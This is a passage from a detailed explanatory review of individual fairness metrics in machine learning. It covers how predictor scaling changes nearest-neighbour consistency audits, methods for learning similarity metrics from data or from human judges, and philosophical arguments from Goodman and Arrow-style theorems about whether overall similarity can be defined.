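Raising k from 5 to 15 lowered the score by 0.026 on Adult and 0.049 on COMPAS. Each drop is about 11 times the average change in a person's score under Maity's strongest noise, but the comparison is rough because the models differ.

Zhao and Ng's own measure compares a person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a threshold distance, so the number of neighbours can vary. The absolute difference is that person's residual. The weight is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. In the main experiments γ is 0.001 and the threshold is 5. Someone at the edge of the neighbourhood has a weight of 0.975, compared with 1 at distance zero, so the weighted average is almost an ordinary average.

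The average also includes the person's own prediction, so someone with nobody else within the threshold gets a residual of zero. Zhao and Ng warn against reading this as perfect fairness and report how many people are isolated: 1.5% on Adult, but at least 25% on WHAS, a small dataset for predicting mortality. Because the threshold is a fixed distance, multiplying every predictor by the same number changes this measure. A large enough multiplier would isolate everyone whose predictors differ from everyone else's and reduce their residuals to zero.

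On Adult, raising the threshold from 4.75 to 6.75 increased the average residual from 0.152 to 0.223. The threshold also affects how Zhao and Ng's method trains the model, so the predictions were not exactly the same. But balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two income classes, fell only from 0.757 to 0.749, so the wider neighbourhoods probably explain most of the increase. Zhao and Ng regard this as a real dependence on the scale of comparison rather than a numerical fault.

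They also point out that a person's residual can change when the comparison cohort changes, even if the person's own prediction stays the same. For a single new applicant, they suggest using a fixed reference population.

### Agreement about models, disagreement about people

Zhao and Ng compared their residual with the diagnostic Waller and co-authors proposed in 2025, each person's own consistency score for yes-or-no predictions. Models that were more consistent by one measure were also more consistent by the other. When Zhao and Ng penalised large residuals heavily during training, the average residual on Adult fell from 0.075 to 0.014, and average consistency with five neighbours rose from 0.893 to 0.947. On COMPAS, consistency rose from 0.880 to 0.990.

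The measures agreed much less about which people had inconsistent predictions. Zhao and Ng ranked everyone from most to least inconsistent under each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For the models trained without a penalty, with five neighbours, the correlation was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS. A second version of the residual, which averages log-odds instead of probabilities, gave 0.29 and −0.04.

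One cause is that yes-or-no predictions hide differences in probability. The model gave one person in the Adult dataset a probability of 0.9999, and also predicted yes for all five nearest neighbours. The person was perfectly consistent on Waller and co-authors' diagnostic, but had a larger residual than 99.7% of people.

Another person had a probability of 0.04 and a prediction that differed from all five neighbours' predictions, yet had one of the smallest residuals. Zhao and Ng attribute such cases to predictions just on either side of the cut-off, but that can't be the reason here if the cut-off was the usual 0.5. More likely, the five nearest people were unlike the wider neighbourhood, or nobody was within the threshold, which made the residual zero automatically. An auditor looking for complainants would have found the first person with one measure and the second with the other.

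### Training with one distance and testing with another

Methods for making a model fairer often need a distance too, and it may not match the auditor's. Zhao and Ng compared several on Adult by the share of people with a residual above 0.005, or half a percentage point:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Share above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 0.767 | 50.0% |
| iFlipper, lowest share of three settings | 0.748 | 54.7% |
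| SenSeI | 0.710 | 19.4% |
| Penalty on gaps between pairs of neighbours | 0.735 | 18.0% |
| Penalty on residuals | 0.737 | 18.1% |

SenSR and SenSeI train a model so that certain changes in people's records have little effect on its predictions, and iFlipper changes the labels in the training data. The last two methods built neighbourhoods by the same rules in training as in the test. This gives them an advantage on this measure, and a test with another scaling might rank the methods differently.

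*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* avoids this mismatch by using Euclidean distance throughout. One of its methods links each person to their nearest neighbours and smooths predictions across those links. On three datasets, this method improved consistency by an average of 4.5 percentage points over logistic regression and reduced accuracy by 1.7 points.

The paper calls the alternative an "apples-to-oranges situation". It suggests that training with Mahalanobis distance might even produce a better Euclidean consistency score, but does not test this. An equally plausible risk is that some of the improvement could disappear if a bank smooths predictions among one set of neighbours and the auditor's scaling produces a partly different set.

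### Experiments that change the predictors

A literature search found no experiment that keeps the decisions fixed, rescales the predictors and reports the change in a consistency score. The closest experiments change the model as well, or measure something else.

*FairPrep* (2019) reports 216 runs on the ricci dataset, which has 118 records and five attributes. Some runs used standardised numerical predictors and others used the original values. Leaving the predictors unscaled could stop a model from learning properly, but it made no difference to decision trees. The runs measured accuracy and differences between groups, so they show how scaling affects predictions rather than how it affects an auditor's choice of neighbours.

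*Fair Preprocessing* (2021) also studies the effect on predictions. It finds that many preprocessing steps introduce bias, and that choosing suitable steps can reduce existing bias.

Distances matter more directly in *A Scalable Algorithm for Individually Fair K-means Clustering* (Bateni, Epasto and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm sorts people into clusters, each with a centre. With ten clusters, the fairness requirement is that each person should have a centre no farther away than the farthest member of the tenth of the population nearest to them. Bateni and colleagues repeated their experiment on Adult without normalising the data and reported no significant effect on their conclusions. But those conclusions concern how fast the algorithm runs and how good its clusters are compared with those of other algorithms, so they could hold even if many people's nearest neighbours changed.

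Research on privacy provides the clearest evidence that altering the predictors can improve a fairness score. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* tests k-anonymity, which replaces exact values with broader categories, and removes some records, until everyone left shares a profile with at least k − 1 others. If a bank recorded Ana, Paul and Quinn as earning $50,000 to $70,000 and being in their thirties, a model that used only those two predictors would have to treat all three alike.

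The study trained new models on the anonymised versions of three datasets. On Adult, the average gap between neighbours' predictions, weighted by their similarity, fell almost to zero once at least ten people shared each profile. Another measure of individual fairness, the largest difference in predictions relative to distance (an approximate Lipschitz constant), mostly got worse when between two and 50 people had to share a profile.

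Meanwhile, the gaps between women and men grew. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the gap in the share the model identified correctly rose from 0.2 in the original data to nearly 0.8 when at least 100 people shared each profile. The gap in the overall share the model predicted to be high earners rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68.

Because the study retrained its models, these results don't isolate the effect of changing neighbours. The paper attributes the better neighbour scores mainly to people's records becoming more alike, not to fairer treatment. It warns that an organisation could use such scores for "fair washing" and recommends checking individual cases as well.

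## Learning the weights from data or from people

Under standardisation, the spread of each column determines how many dollars count as much as a year of age. Several researchers have tried to choose these weights deliberately. Some fit them to past outcomes, some remove differences associated with race or gender, and others ask people which individuals are similar. A weight that can adjust freely cancels any change of units, but it also inherits any flaws in the data or human judgements used to learn it.

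### Weights fitted to past outcomes

Zemel and colleagues, who introduced the consistency score, let their own method choose its distance. It re-encodes each person by closeness to a set of prototypes, and measures closeness with a separate weight for each predictor:

d(x, v) = α₁(x₁ − v₁)² + α₂(x₂ − v₂)² + … + αₘ(xₘ − vₘ)²

Here x is the person's record, v is a prototype and the α's are the weights. The weights and prototypes are fitted jointly.

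Suppose the distance formula gives income, in thousands of dollars, a weight of 0.0025 and age, in years, a weight of 0.01. Because the formula squares the gaps, a one-year age gap counts as much as an income gap of √(0.01/0.0025) = 2 thousand dollars. If the bank records income in single dollars instead, every squared income gap becomes a million times larger. Dividing the income weight by a million restores the original distances, so a one-year age gap still counts as much as a $2,000 income gap.

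The rest of the method does depend on units, though. The fitting procedure minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between the protected group and everyone else in how often their members map to each prototype, the error in predicting the recorded outcome, and the reconstruction error, which measures how well the prototypes reproduce each person's original record. The reconstruction error is the sum of squared gaps between the original and reconstructed values, without the α's. If the reconstruction misses Ana's income by $1,000 and her age by five years, the error is 1 + 25 = 26 with income in thousands, and 1,000,025 with income in dollars. With income in dollars, reproducing incomes accurately therefore reduces the error far more than reproducing ages accurately.

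Zemel and colleagues multiply the reconstruction error by 0.01 in their experiments. Changing that multiplier wouldn't restore the balance between income and age, because it applies to both. Setting it to zero would make the method independent of units, but the method would then no longer favour new records that preserve information beyond what predicts the outcome. The remaining option is to standardise the columns first, which again requires choosing between z-scores, ranges and other scalings.

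The method also fits separate weights for the protected group and for everyone else. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where high grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sport does. A single set of weights that suited one community would disadvantage the other. With separate weights, however, a woman and a man with identical records can be at different distances from the same prototype.

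On the Adult census data, the weights for women and men differed most on whether someone had never married, which counted for more among women. Zemel and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can adapt to a setting where group membership matters. The difference may also reflect how employers treated married women. Weights that predict past pay well will reflect whatever determined past pay, including discrimination. Loan records are also incomplete, because they show repayment only for people who received loans.

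The method addresses biased outcomes with a term that compares the two groups. On the Adult test data, the average probability of belonging to a prototype never differed between women and men by more than 0.0027. The term protects strongly against disparity between groups, but it doesn't correct the weights, which can make the wrong people within each group look alike even when both groups map to the prototypes equally often.

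### Deleting the differences that go with a protected group

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from differences that should not count. Their first method, FACE, needs groups of records that people regard as comparable for the task, although they differ in race, gender or another sensitive attribute. The distance has the Mahalanobis form, with a learned matrix Σ where the usual formula has the inverse covariance matrix:

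d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ (x − y), where Σ = I − QQᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, which on its own would give squared Euclidean distance. The columns of Q are the directions to ignore. To find them, FACE subtracts each group's average record from its members' records, leaving only the differences within groups. It then finds the directions along which those differences are largest. The user chooses the number of directions beforehand.

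Suppose a panel picks pairs of one woman and one man it considers equally good loan candidates, and the members of each pair differ mainly in income. Q then points along the income axis, and Σ removes income from the distance. Paul is two years older than Ana and Quinn is nine years older, so Paul is now nearer to Ana. Income is ignored for everyone, so two women with very different incomes also count as alike if they match on the other predictors.

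FACE gives no basis for weighting the remaining predictors against each other. If the table also has a column for time in the job, Σ gives both it and age a weight of one, in whatever units the table uses. Recording time in the job in months instead of years would make it count 12 times as much.

The main theoretical result bounds the error in Σ by a sum of two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparable pairs. The other is

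b = 1/(R − 1),

where R is the smallest variation due to the sensitive attributes, across the directions to be removed, divided by the largest variation from any other source. This part stays the same however many pairs the panel supplies. If R is 11, b is 0.1. If R is 2, b is 1, which is no guarantee at all, because two matrices of this kind can never be more than 1 apart. FACE therefore depends on people finding records that really do match in every relevant respect.

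That is fairly easy for words. Language models often represent each word as a list of numbers, and distances between these lists can reflect stereotypes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as comparable, reasoning that software for tasks such as screening CVs should treat all names alike. They then ran ten standard association tests. Three of these test for harmless links, such as flowers with pleasant words, and all three links remained. The other seven test for unwanted associations, and only two of those were statistically significant after FACE removed 50 directions. In one test of whether European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, the standardised effect fell from 1.36 to 0.33.

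Their second method, EXPLORE, learns the whole matrix from pairs that people have labelled comparable or not. It assumes that the probability of a "comparable" label is 2/(1 + exp(D)), where D is the squared distance under Σ. Under this model, identical records always get the label, and a pair with D = 1 gets it 54% of the time. Because EXPLORE can adjust every weight, changing units does not affect the best-fitting distances. It also handles contradictory labels better than FACE does.

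When Mukherjee and colleagues applied EXPLORE to Adult, however, they labelled pairs by a rule instead of asking people to judge them. Two people were comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income class, and not comparable if their income classes differed. The researchers also removed a direction that predicts gender, then used the learned distance to train a model with SenSR. Without gender as an input, the model gave 99.3% of people the same prediction when the test switched their race and gender, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary neural network. Balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. The labels came from recorded incomes, so the objection about past outcomes applies too.

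### Questions for an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, gets the metric from a human arbiter who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can tell who is similar to whom, but need not be able to explain how. The main version of the method assumes one arbiter, or several who always agree, and answers that never change or contradict each other.

The arbiter answers two kinds of question. For a triplet question, the arbiter decides whether Ana is closer to Paul or to Quinn. For a real-valued question, the arbiter gives the distance between two people as a number from 0 to 1. Few people are used to giving consistent numbers of this kind, so Ilvento treats real-valued questions as demanding and tries to ask as few as possible.

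The method saves questions by aiming for something weaker than the full metric. A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with distances that are too small also satisfies it with the true ones. Ilvento therefore picks one person r as a representative and defines

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|.

D is the arbiter's metric. By the triangle inequality, D_r(x, y) is never larger than D(x, y).

If Ana is the representative, the algorithm first sorts all the other applicants by their distance from her, using only triplet questions. The arbiter then gives the distances from Ana to the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a chosen error, the algorithm splits the list in half and repeats this check on each half. Otherwise it assigns everyone in that stretch the same distance. For 1,000 applicants and an error of 0.05, this takes on the order of 10,000 triplet questions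 and 20 real-valued questions. Asking about every pair would take 499,500 real-valued questions. At ten seconds each, 10,000 triplet questions would still take one arbiter about 28 hours.

With only one representative, the method can greatly underestimate distances. If Paul and Quinn are both 0.3 from Ana, it puts them at distance zero from each other, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Ilvento reduces this error by using several representatives and keeping the largest resulting distance for each pair. For the Lipschitz condition, the remaining underestimates only make the requirement stricter than it should be. They are more serious in a nearest-neighbour audit, because a distance that is too small can put the wrong person among someone's neighbours.

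But such an audit needs only the order of the distances, so enough triplet answers about Ana would identify her nearest neighbours without real-valued questions, predictors or units. The method does need predictors to cover people the arbiter never saw, because it has to learn from their records whether each is within a given distance of a representative.

Ilvento also analyses a more realistic arbiter, who may call a comparison too close to judge and whose numbers may be off by a limited amount. The method still works and needs fewer questions, but its errors are larger.

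### Ratings by former jurors

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a metric from real people. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant read descriptions of the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida, rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether to grant bail.

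Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from the ratings instead of asking about it, assuming that defendants with closer ratings are more alike. This lets researchers reuse judgements made for other purposes. It also means that a young defendant with one serious charge and an older one with many minor charges count as similar if a juror thinks they pose the same risk.

They fitted three kinds of Mahalanobis distance to the ratings of 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating the split ten times. The learned distances were slightly better than Euclidean distance and the covariance-based Mahalanobis distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours, and clearly better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

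A further test used the risk scores that the COMPAS software gave defendants, on a scale from 1 to 10, in place of the jurors' ratings. The table shows the share of comparisons that each distance got wrong. A larger minimum gap in scores leaves only the more clear-cut comparisons:

| Minimum gap in scores | Euclidean | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% |
| 4 | 35% | 30% |
| 6 | 31% | 29% |

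Wang and colleagues' method beats the alternatives by two to five percentage points. They call this a large margin, but the reported uncertainty on most of the figures is three to four points. Even the learned distance gets more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

On average, the jurors granted bail to 43% of the defendants they thought likely to reoffend, but one juror granted it to none and another to 96%. They may still have agreed about which defendants were similar, because two jurors can rank defendants in the same order of risk and draw the line in different places. The figures do suggest that agreeing on a metric of risk would resolve only part of people's disagreement. The jurors' judgements were also partly guesses about outcomes, because they gained ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do and lost ten cents for each that didn't.

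### More like Paul or more like Quinn?

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use triplet questions alone and allow for mistakes in the answers. They assume that the answers follow a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcomes of pairwise contests. If the question is whether person i is more similar to j or to k, then

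P(the answer is k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

The farther away j is compared with k, the more likely the answer is k. The distance has the Mahalanobis form, d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀK(x − y), and the task is to recover the matrix K from the answers.

Suppose people are asked whether Ana is more like Paul or Quinn, and K gives the same distances as z-scores in the table of 1,000 applicants. Paul's squared distance from Ana is 1.03 and Quinn's is 0.57, so the probability of the answer "Quinn" is 1/(1 + exp(0.57 − 1.03)), or about 61%. If every distance were twice as large, the squared distances would be four times as large and the probability would be 86%. The overall size of K therefore reflects how consistently people answer. It does not directly indicate how large a difference in treatment is acceptable, so an auditor using K in the Lipschitz condition would still have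 to choose a constant to multiply the distances by.

The calculation also runs backwards, from answers to weights. Let a be the weight on squared income gaps, in thousands of dollars, and b the weight on squared age gaps. The log-odds of the answer "Quinn" are

a(20² − 2²) + b(2² − 9²) = 396a − 77b.

One question can't determine two weights, so suppose a panel also considers whether Quinn is more like Ana or more like Paul. The log-odds of "Ana" are 320a − 32b. If 61% of the panel say "Quinn" to the first question and 64% say "Ana" to the second, then a is about 0.0025 and b about 0.0071. A year of age then counts as much as √(b/a) thousand dollars, or roughly $1,700.

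Suppose another panel gives the same answers to the second question, but only 45% of its members say "Quinn" to the first. A year then counts for about $2,400, which is above the point where Paul becomes Ana's nearest neighbour. If the bank made the decisions described earlier, Ana's own consistency with one neighbour would be 1 under the first panel's weights and 0 under the second's.

With many predictors and noisy answers, solving equations by hand isn't practical. Olson and colleagues look for the matrix that makes the observed answers most likely. They write K as AAᵀ, where A has fewer columns than there are predictors, so the distance depends on only a few combinations of predictors. They then minimise the average of

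log(1 + exp(−y[d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)]))

over all the questions, where y is 1 if the answer was k and −1 if it was j. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts A in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, can go wrong if it starts far from the right answer. The algorithm therefore begins with a rough estimate. It uses an existing ranking method to estimate the distances between people from the answers, then finds a matrix that roughly reproduces those distances. Gradient descent starts from there.

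With high probability and for a large enough sample, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n, where T is the number of gradient steps and n is the number of people. The first term soon becomes negligible as T grows. Halving the second requires twice as many people and about eight times as many questions, because the questions cover a fixed share of all possible triplets.

Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on two artificial datasets and on real records of employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each, they generated a random matrix, simulated answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and tried to recover the matrix from those answers. The estimates converged quickly to the true matrix. They then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and measured how much worse the networks did on people similar to those in the data. The result was within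 1% of the result under the true metric on all five datasets.

These experiments show that the algorithm works when people answer exactly as the model assumes. No human judges took part, so the experiments don't show whether people do answer that way. They also don't show how few questions would be enough. The artificial datasets had 120 people each, and the simulation answered half of the 1.7 million possible questions about them. At ten seconds each, those 840,000 questions would take more than 2,300 hours. A real panel could answer only a tiny fraction of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

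### Learning without a full metric

Some methods use people's judgements about pairs without deriving a distance between every two people from them. In 2019, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum proposed pairwise fair representations, which re-encode records so that people whom human judges consider equally deserving end up close together. The judges need to assess only some pairs and do not assign numerical distances.

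Other methods learn from a judge's objections. In a 2018 method by Gillen, Jung, Kearns and Roth, an auditor looks at each batch of decisions and points out every pair of people the learner has treated unfairly. The learner gradually infers the auditor's metric, provided the metric is a Mahalanobis distance and the auditor reports all violations exactly.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops both conditions. In each round, a small group of people arrives and the model gives each of them a probability of approval. The auditor objects if the probabilities for any two people differ by more than the auditor's own distance between those people plus a tolerance. Suppose the model gives Ana 50% and Ben 80%, the auditor would put them 0.05 apart, and the tolerance is 0.1. The gap of 0.3 exceeds 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the auditor names Ana and Ben.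 The auditor doesn't have to state the distance or mention any other pair, and the distance doesn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality or stay the same from one round to the next.

The model then updates using the objection and the true outcomes. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the number of rounds with an objection grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The same limit applies to the model's extra errors compared with the best rule that would have drawn no objections. If the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the limit on objections grows only about tenfold, so the limit on the share of rounds with an objection falls.

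The auditor compares only people who arrive in the same round. But if applicants are a random sample from a fixed population, the average of the models over all rounds is also approximately fair to pairs the auditor never compared. After T rounds, the share of pairs with a clear violation is at most on the order of 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, this bound is 10% after 10,000 rounds and 5% after 160,000, so guaranteeing a low share takes a lot of auditing. The method also doesn't produce a list of anyone's nearest neighbours, so it can't supply the distance for a consistency score.

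If judges can assess only a few pairs, software can try to predict the rest. *FairExpand*, by Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), does this for networks. It trains a model to treat the members of each known similar pair alike, uses the result to predict which other pairs are similar, and repeats both steps. On a network of co-authors, it reduced the measured inconsistency between similar people by 91%, while a score for classification accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Pairwise fair representations removed almost all the inconsistency, but their accuracy score fell to 0.46.

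Some of the added pairs are random, which helps the method reach parts of the network where nobody has judged anyone, but it treats those pairs as similar with no evidence that they are. In the experiments, Salganik and colleagues simulated the expert judgements instead of collecting them from people. They used the cosine similarity of people's predictors, which is the cosine of the angle between two records. This measure also depends on units. Quinn is more similar to Ana than Paul is when income is in thousands of dollars, but Paul is more similar when it is in dollars.

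ICX, a 2025 dashboard, lets users define similarity themselves. This makes the choice of weights explicit, but two users with different settings could reach different verdicts on the same decisions.

### When judges share a bias or disagree

Averaging the answers of many judges reduces random mistakes. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that it does not reduce mistakes that most judges make in the same direction. Psychologists have found that people have unconscious biases about race, gender and other matters. A metric learned from their judgements may reproduce those biases, although it is meant to detect unfairness.

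Suppose a year of age should count for $2,000, and each judge's estimate has a random error of about $500. The random error in the average is about $100 with 25 judges and $10 with 2,500. If the judges also share a prejudice about age that adds $600 to all their estimates, the average approaches $2,600 as the panel grows, and Paul replaces Quinn as Ana's nearest neighbour. Adding judges makes the average look more certain because it reduces the random error, but it doesn't reduce the $600 bias.

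Ilvento requires the arbiter to have no explicit biases, but this doesn't rule out biases the arbiter is unaware of. Fleisher adds that dropping the metric, as Bechavod and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem either, because an auditor with an implicit bias will overlook some unfair pairs and object to some fair ones.

Fleisher doesn't conclude that researchers should stop asking people. Moral philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, and they check these against principles and theories they have reason to accept. For learned metrics, Fleisher recommends adding group measures, such as a comparison of approval rates, which can reveal a bias that shows up only across many decisions. The bank could learn from such a comparison that something has gone wrong for older applicants, but not which weight caused it.

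When people disagree, a different approach is needed because there may be no shared judgement to recover. Mukherjee and colleagues believe that people in many fields agree about fairness more than they disagree, and want the metric to encode only the points of agreement. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) replaces the single auditor with a panel and counts a pair as a violation only if at least a share γ of the panel objects. On a panel of 20, ten auditors must object if γ is 0.5, but one is enough if γ is 0.05, which lets the strictest auditor decide. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) studies a broader class of schemes for combining auditors' views. These rules make the handling of disagreement explicit, but someone still has to choose γ and the panel.

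For a nearest-neighbour audit, it may be better to treat the judges separately than to combine them. An auditor could calculate an exchange rate for each judge, use the lowest and highest as the ends of a range, and report only the verdicts that hold across the whole range.

### The similarity that a model already implies

People may find it easier to criticise a metric than to invent one. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, therefore start with a finished model and ask which metric would make it fair. Many metrics would, because increasing distances only relaxes the Lipschitz condition. They look for a minimal metric, which means that the model meets the condition under it but would violate the condition under any other metric of the same type that reduces the distance for at least one pair and increases it for none.

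If any metric is allowed, the answer is useless. The minimal metric is then the difference between the model's outputs for two people, which only restates what the model does. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore restrict the search to weighted distances on the predictors. For a linear model with coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on, they prove that the only minimal metric of this type is

d(x, y) = |β₁||x₁ − y₁| + |β₂||x₂ − y₂| + … + |βₘ||xₘ − yₘ|.

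This is a Manhattan distance with the sizes of the coefficients as weights.

Suppose the bank's model adds 0.4 percentage points to an applicant's chance of approval for every $1,000 of income and 0.3 points for every year of age. Under the minimal metric, Ana is 0.086 from Paul and 0.035 from Quinn, and a year of age counts as much as $750 of income. Recording income in single dollars would make the income coefficient a thousand times smaller but wouldn't change these distances. The bank's critics can now argue about specific choices, such as whether age should count at all and whether $750 a year is too much.

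The metric can't show that the bank's model is fair, because every model is fair under its own minimal metric. It also shows only which predictors the model uses directly. A weight of zero on race means that race doesn't enter the formula, but a large weight on postcode might have much the same effect as using race.

Neural networks have no simple list of coefficients, so Yeom and Fredrikson adjust the network to fit a metric instead. They make many copies of a person's record, add random noise to each, run the network on them and use the share of copies that get each prediction as its probability. With the right amount of noise for each predictor, the adjusted network satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any weighted distance they choose. They took the weights from linear models trained on the same data. On four real datasets, the networks adjusted with normally distributed noise were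 often about as accurate as the originals.

An auditor using nearest neighbours should be wary of taking weights from the model under audit. As in the earlier income cut-off example, a distance that gives more weight to the predictors the bank already uses tends to raise the consistency score, whether or not the bank should rely on them.

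## Whether the choice of scale is a moral judgement

Standardised and learned scales free an audit from the units in a bank's table, but the auditor still needs a reason to think that the resulting exchange rate is the right one. Some critics conclude that individual fairness can't explain what fairness is. Applied to predictors and scales, the argument has five steps:

1. To apply individual fairness, someone has to say who is more similar to whom.
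2. When neither of two candidates dominates the other, ranking them takes an exchange rate between predictors.
3. No fact about the data shows which exchange rate is morally right.
4. So whoever sets the scale has already judged what matters.
5. So individual fairness presupposes a view of what is fair, and can't define fairness.

The conclusion is Fleisher's. The opening steps belong to an older dispute among philosophers over whether things can be more or less similar overall.

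### Similarity in general and similarity for a task

Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) considers measuring how alike two things are by counting the properties they share. If a property is just a class of things, then any two things in a universe of three share exactly two properties, because both belong to the class of just those two and to the class of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If the universe held only 1,000 applicants, Ana would share 2⁹⁹⁸ properties with Quinn and the same number with Paul.

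A useful comparison therefore has to weigh properties by importance, which Goodman called "a highly volatile matter" because it changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, so they would give different answers about which bags are most alike.

Individual fairness concerns similarity for a particular task, which gives it a context, and Goodman accepted that similarity is clear enough when the context is narrow. In the pilot's task one property is decisive, but a lender's task usually involves several predictors, so Goodman's warning still applies there. He wrote that even with a reliable measure of closeness on each quality, people have no constant measure of overall similarity, because the relative weights of the qualities vary so much.

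### Arrow's theorem applied to similarity

Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argues that there is a more fundamental problem than shifting weights. He adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no procedure for combining voters' preferences into a collective ranking meets certain conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). Morreau replaces the voters with respects of similarity. In Ana's case, each predictor takes the place of a voter, and the order of the other applicants by closeness to Ana on that predictor replaces the voter's preferences.

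With at least three candidates and two predictors, Arrow's conditions then become:

- The method works for every combination of orders on the predictors.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- A candidate who is closer on every predictor is closer overall.
- Whether Paul or Quinn is closer overall depends only on which of them is closer on each predictor.
- No predictor is a dictator, meaning one whose order always prevails.

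No method meets all five. Morreau concludes that if overall similarity depends only on comparisons in several respects, one respect has to be a dictator.

He shows how some simple methods fail. Relying on dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Counting the respects in which each candidate is closer can produce a cycle, as in his example of three people who may resemble you:

| Respect | Closest to you | Next | Farthest |
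|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alfie | Bozo | Coco |
| Second | Bozo | Coco | Alfie |
| Third | Coco | Alfie | Bozo |

Alfie is closer than Bozo in two respects out of three, Bozo is closer than Coco in two, and Coco is closer than Alfie in two. Ranking the respects by importance avoids this cycle, but then the top-ranked respect decides every comparison unless there is a tie. If income comes first and age only breaks ties, an 80-year-old who earns $51,999 is more like Ana than Quinn is.

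The theorem does not apply to Euclidean distance, which breaks the fourth condition by using the size of each gap as well as the order. Suppose a year of age counts for as much as $8,333 of income, as under min-max scaling, so that Paul is nearer to Ana than Quinn is. If Quinn were 33 instead of 39, Quinn would be nearer overall, even though Paul would still be closer in age and Quinn would still be closer in income.

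Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, recommend this general kind of escape, arguing that anyone who wants overall similarity has to add assumptions about how to measure its aspects, or the theorem applies. Morreau doesn't think measurement is enough. In his view, more similarity in one respect generally doesn't make up for less in another, even when people can measure both differences. That may be right for the comparisons between possible worlds he has in mind, but it is harder to believe about lending, where people trade income against savings all the time. The problem also arises outside similarity. Morreau notes in a later paper that Samir Okasha applied the same theorem to the choice between scientific theories, which scientists also judge by several criteria.

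An auditor can compare gaps without choosing units by multiplying them instead of adding them. Paul's gaps from Ana give 20,000 × 2 = 40,000 and Quinn's give 2,000 × 9 = 18,000, so Quinn is nearer. Switching to yen or months multiplies both products by the same number, so the order doesn't change. But the method makes anyone of exactly Ana's age a perfect match, whatever their income, because one of the gaps is zero. It also contains a trade-off, since doubling the income gap counts for as much as doubling the age gap. If the auditor gives age more weight by raising its gap to a power, Paul becomes nearer once the power exceeds about 1.53. The second step's claim that ranking requires an exchange rate therefore needs a small correction, because ranking requires some trade-off between predictors, though not always one in dollars per year.

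### Comparing people without a trade-off

An auditor could avoid trade-offs by comparing people only where dominance holds. The verdicts would then stay the same under any change of units. But dominance becomes rare as predictors are added, so the auditor would reach few verdicts and could seldom identify k nearest neighbours for anyone.

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing notion, meritocratic fairness, which forbids treating a less qualified person better than a more qualified one. It needs only a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose a bank's order counts one applicant as more qualified than another when they have a higher income and more time in the job. Ben was ahead of Ana on both, by £400 and one month, so the bank could approve him and refuse her. Ana's complaint was that such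 a small gap didn't justify such a large difference in treatment, but an order doesn't record how large a gap is. Fleisher finds partial orders promising but, for the same reason, expects them to constrain decisions less than a metric does.

The convexity requirement that Ben-David and colleagues suggest does better, because changing the units doesn't affect it. It rules out refusing someone who lies between people who were approved. Suppose the bank approves a 26-year-old who earns $40,000 and a 34-year-old who earns $60,000, but refuses Ana, who is 30 and earns $50,000. She is halfway between them on both predictors, and she still is if income is measured in yen or age in months. More generally, the approved people mark out a region, and anyone inside it whom the bank refuses has grounds for complaint. Showing that someone is inside the region takes at most three approved people with two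 predictors, and at most 11 with ten.

Taking the logarithm of income can still change who lies between whom. The requirement also involves a judgement about the task. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has $80,000 in either income or savings. An applicant with $40,000 of each lies halfway between an approved applicant with $80,000 in income and no savings and another with $80,000 in savings and no income. Refusing this applicant is unfair only if a mixture of two good profiles is at least as good as either of them, which the bank may have reason to doubt.

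### Relevance to an outcome

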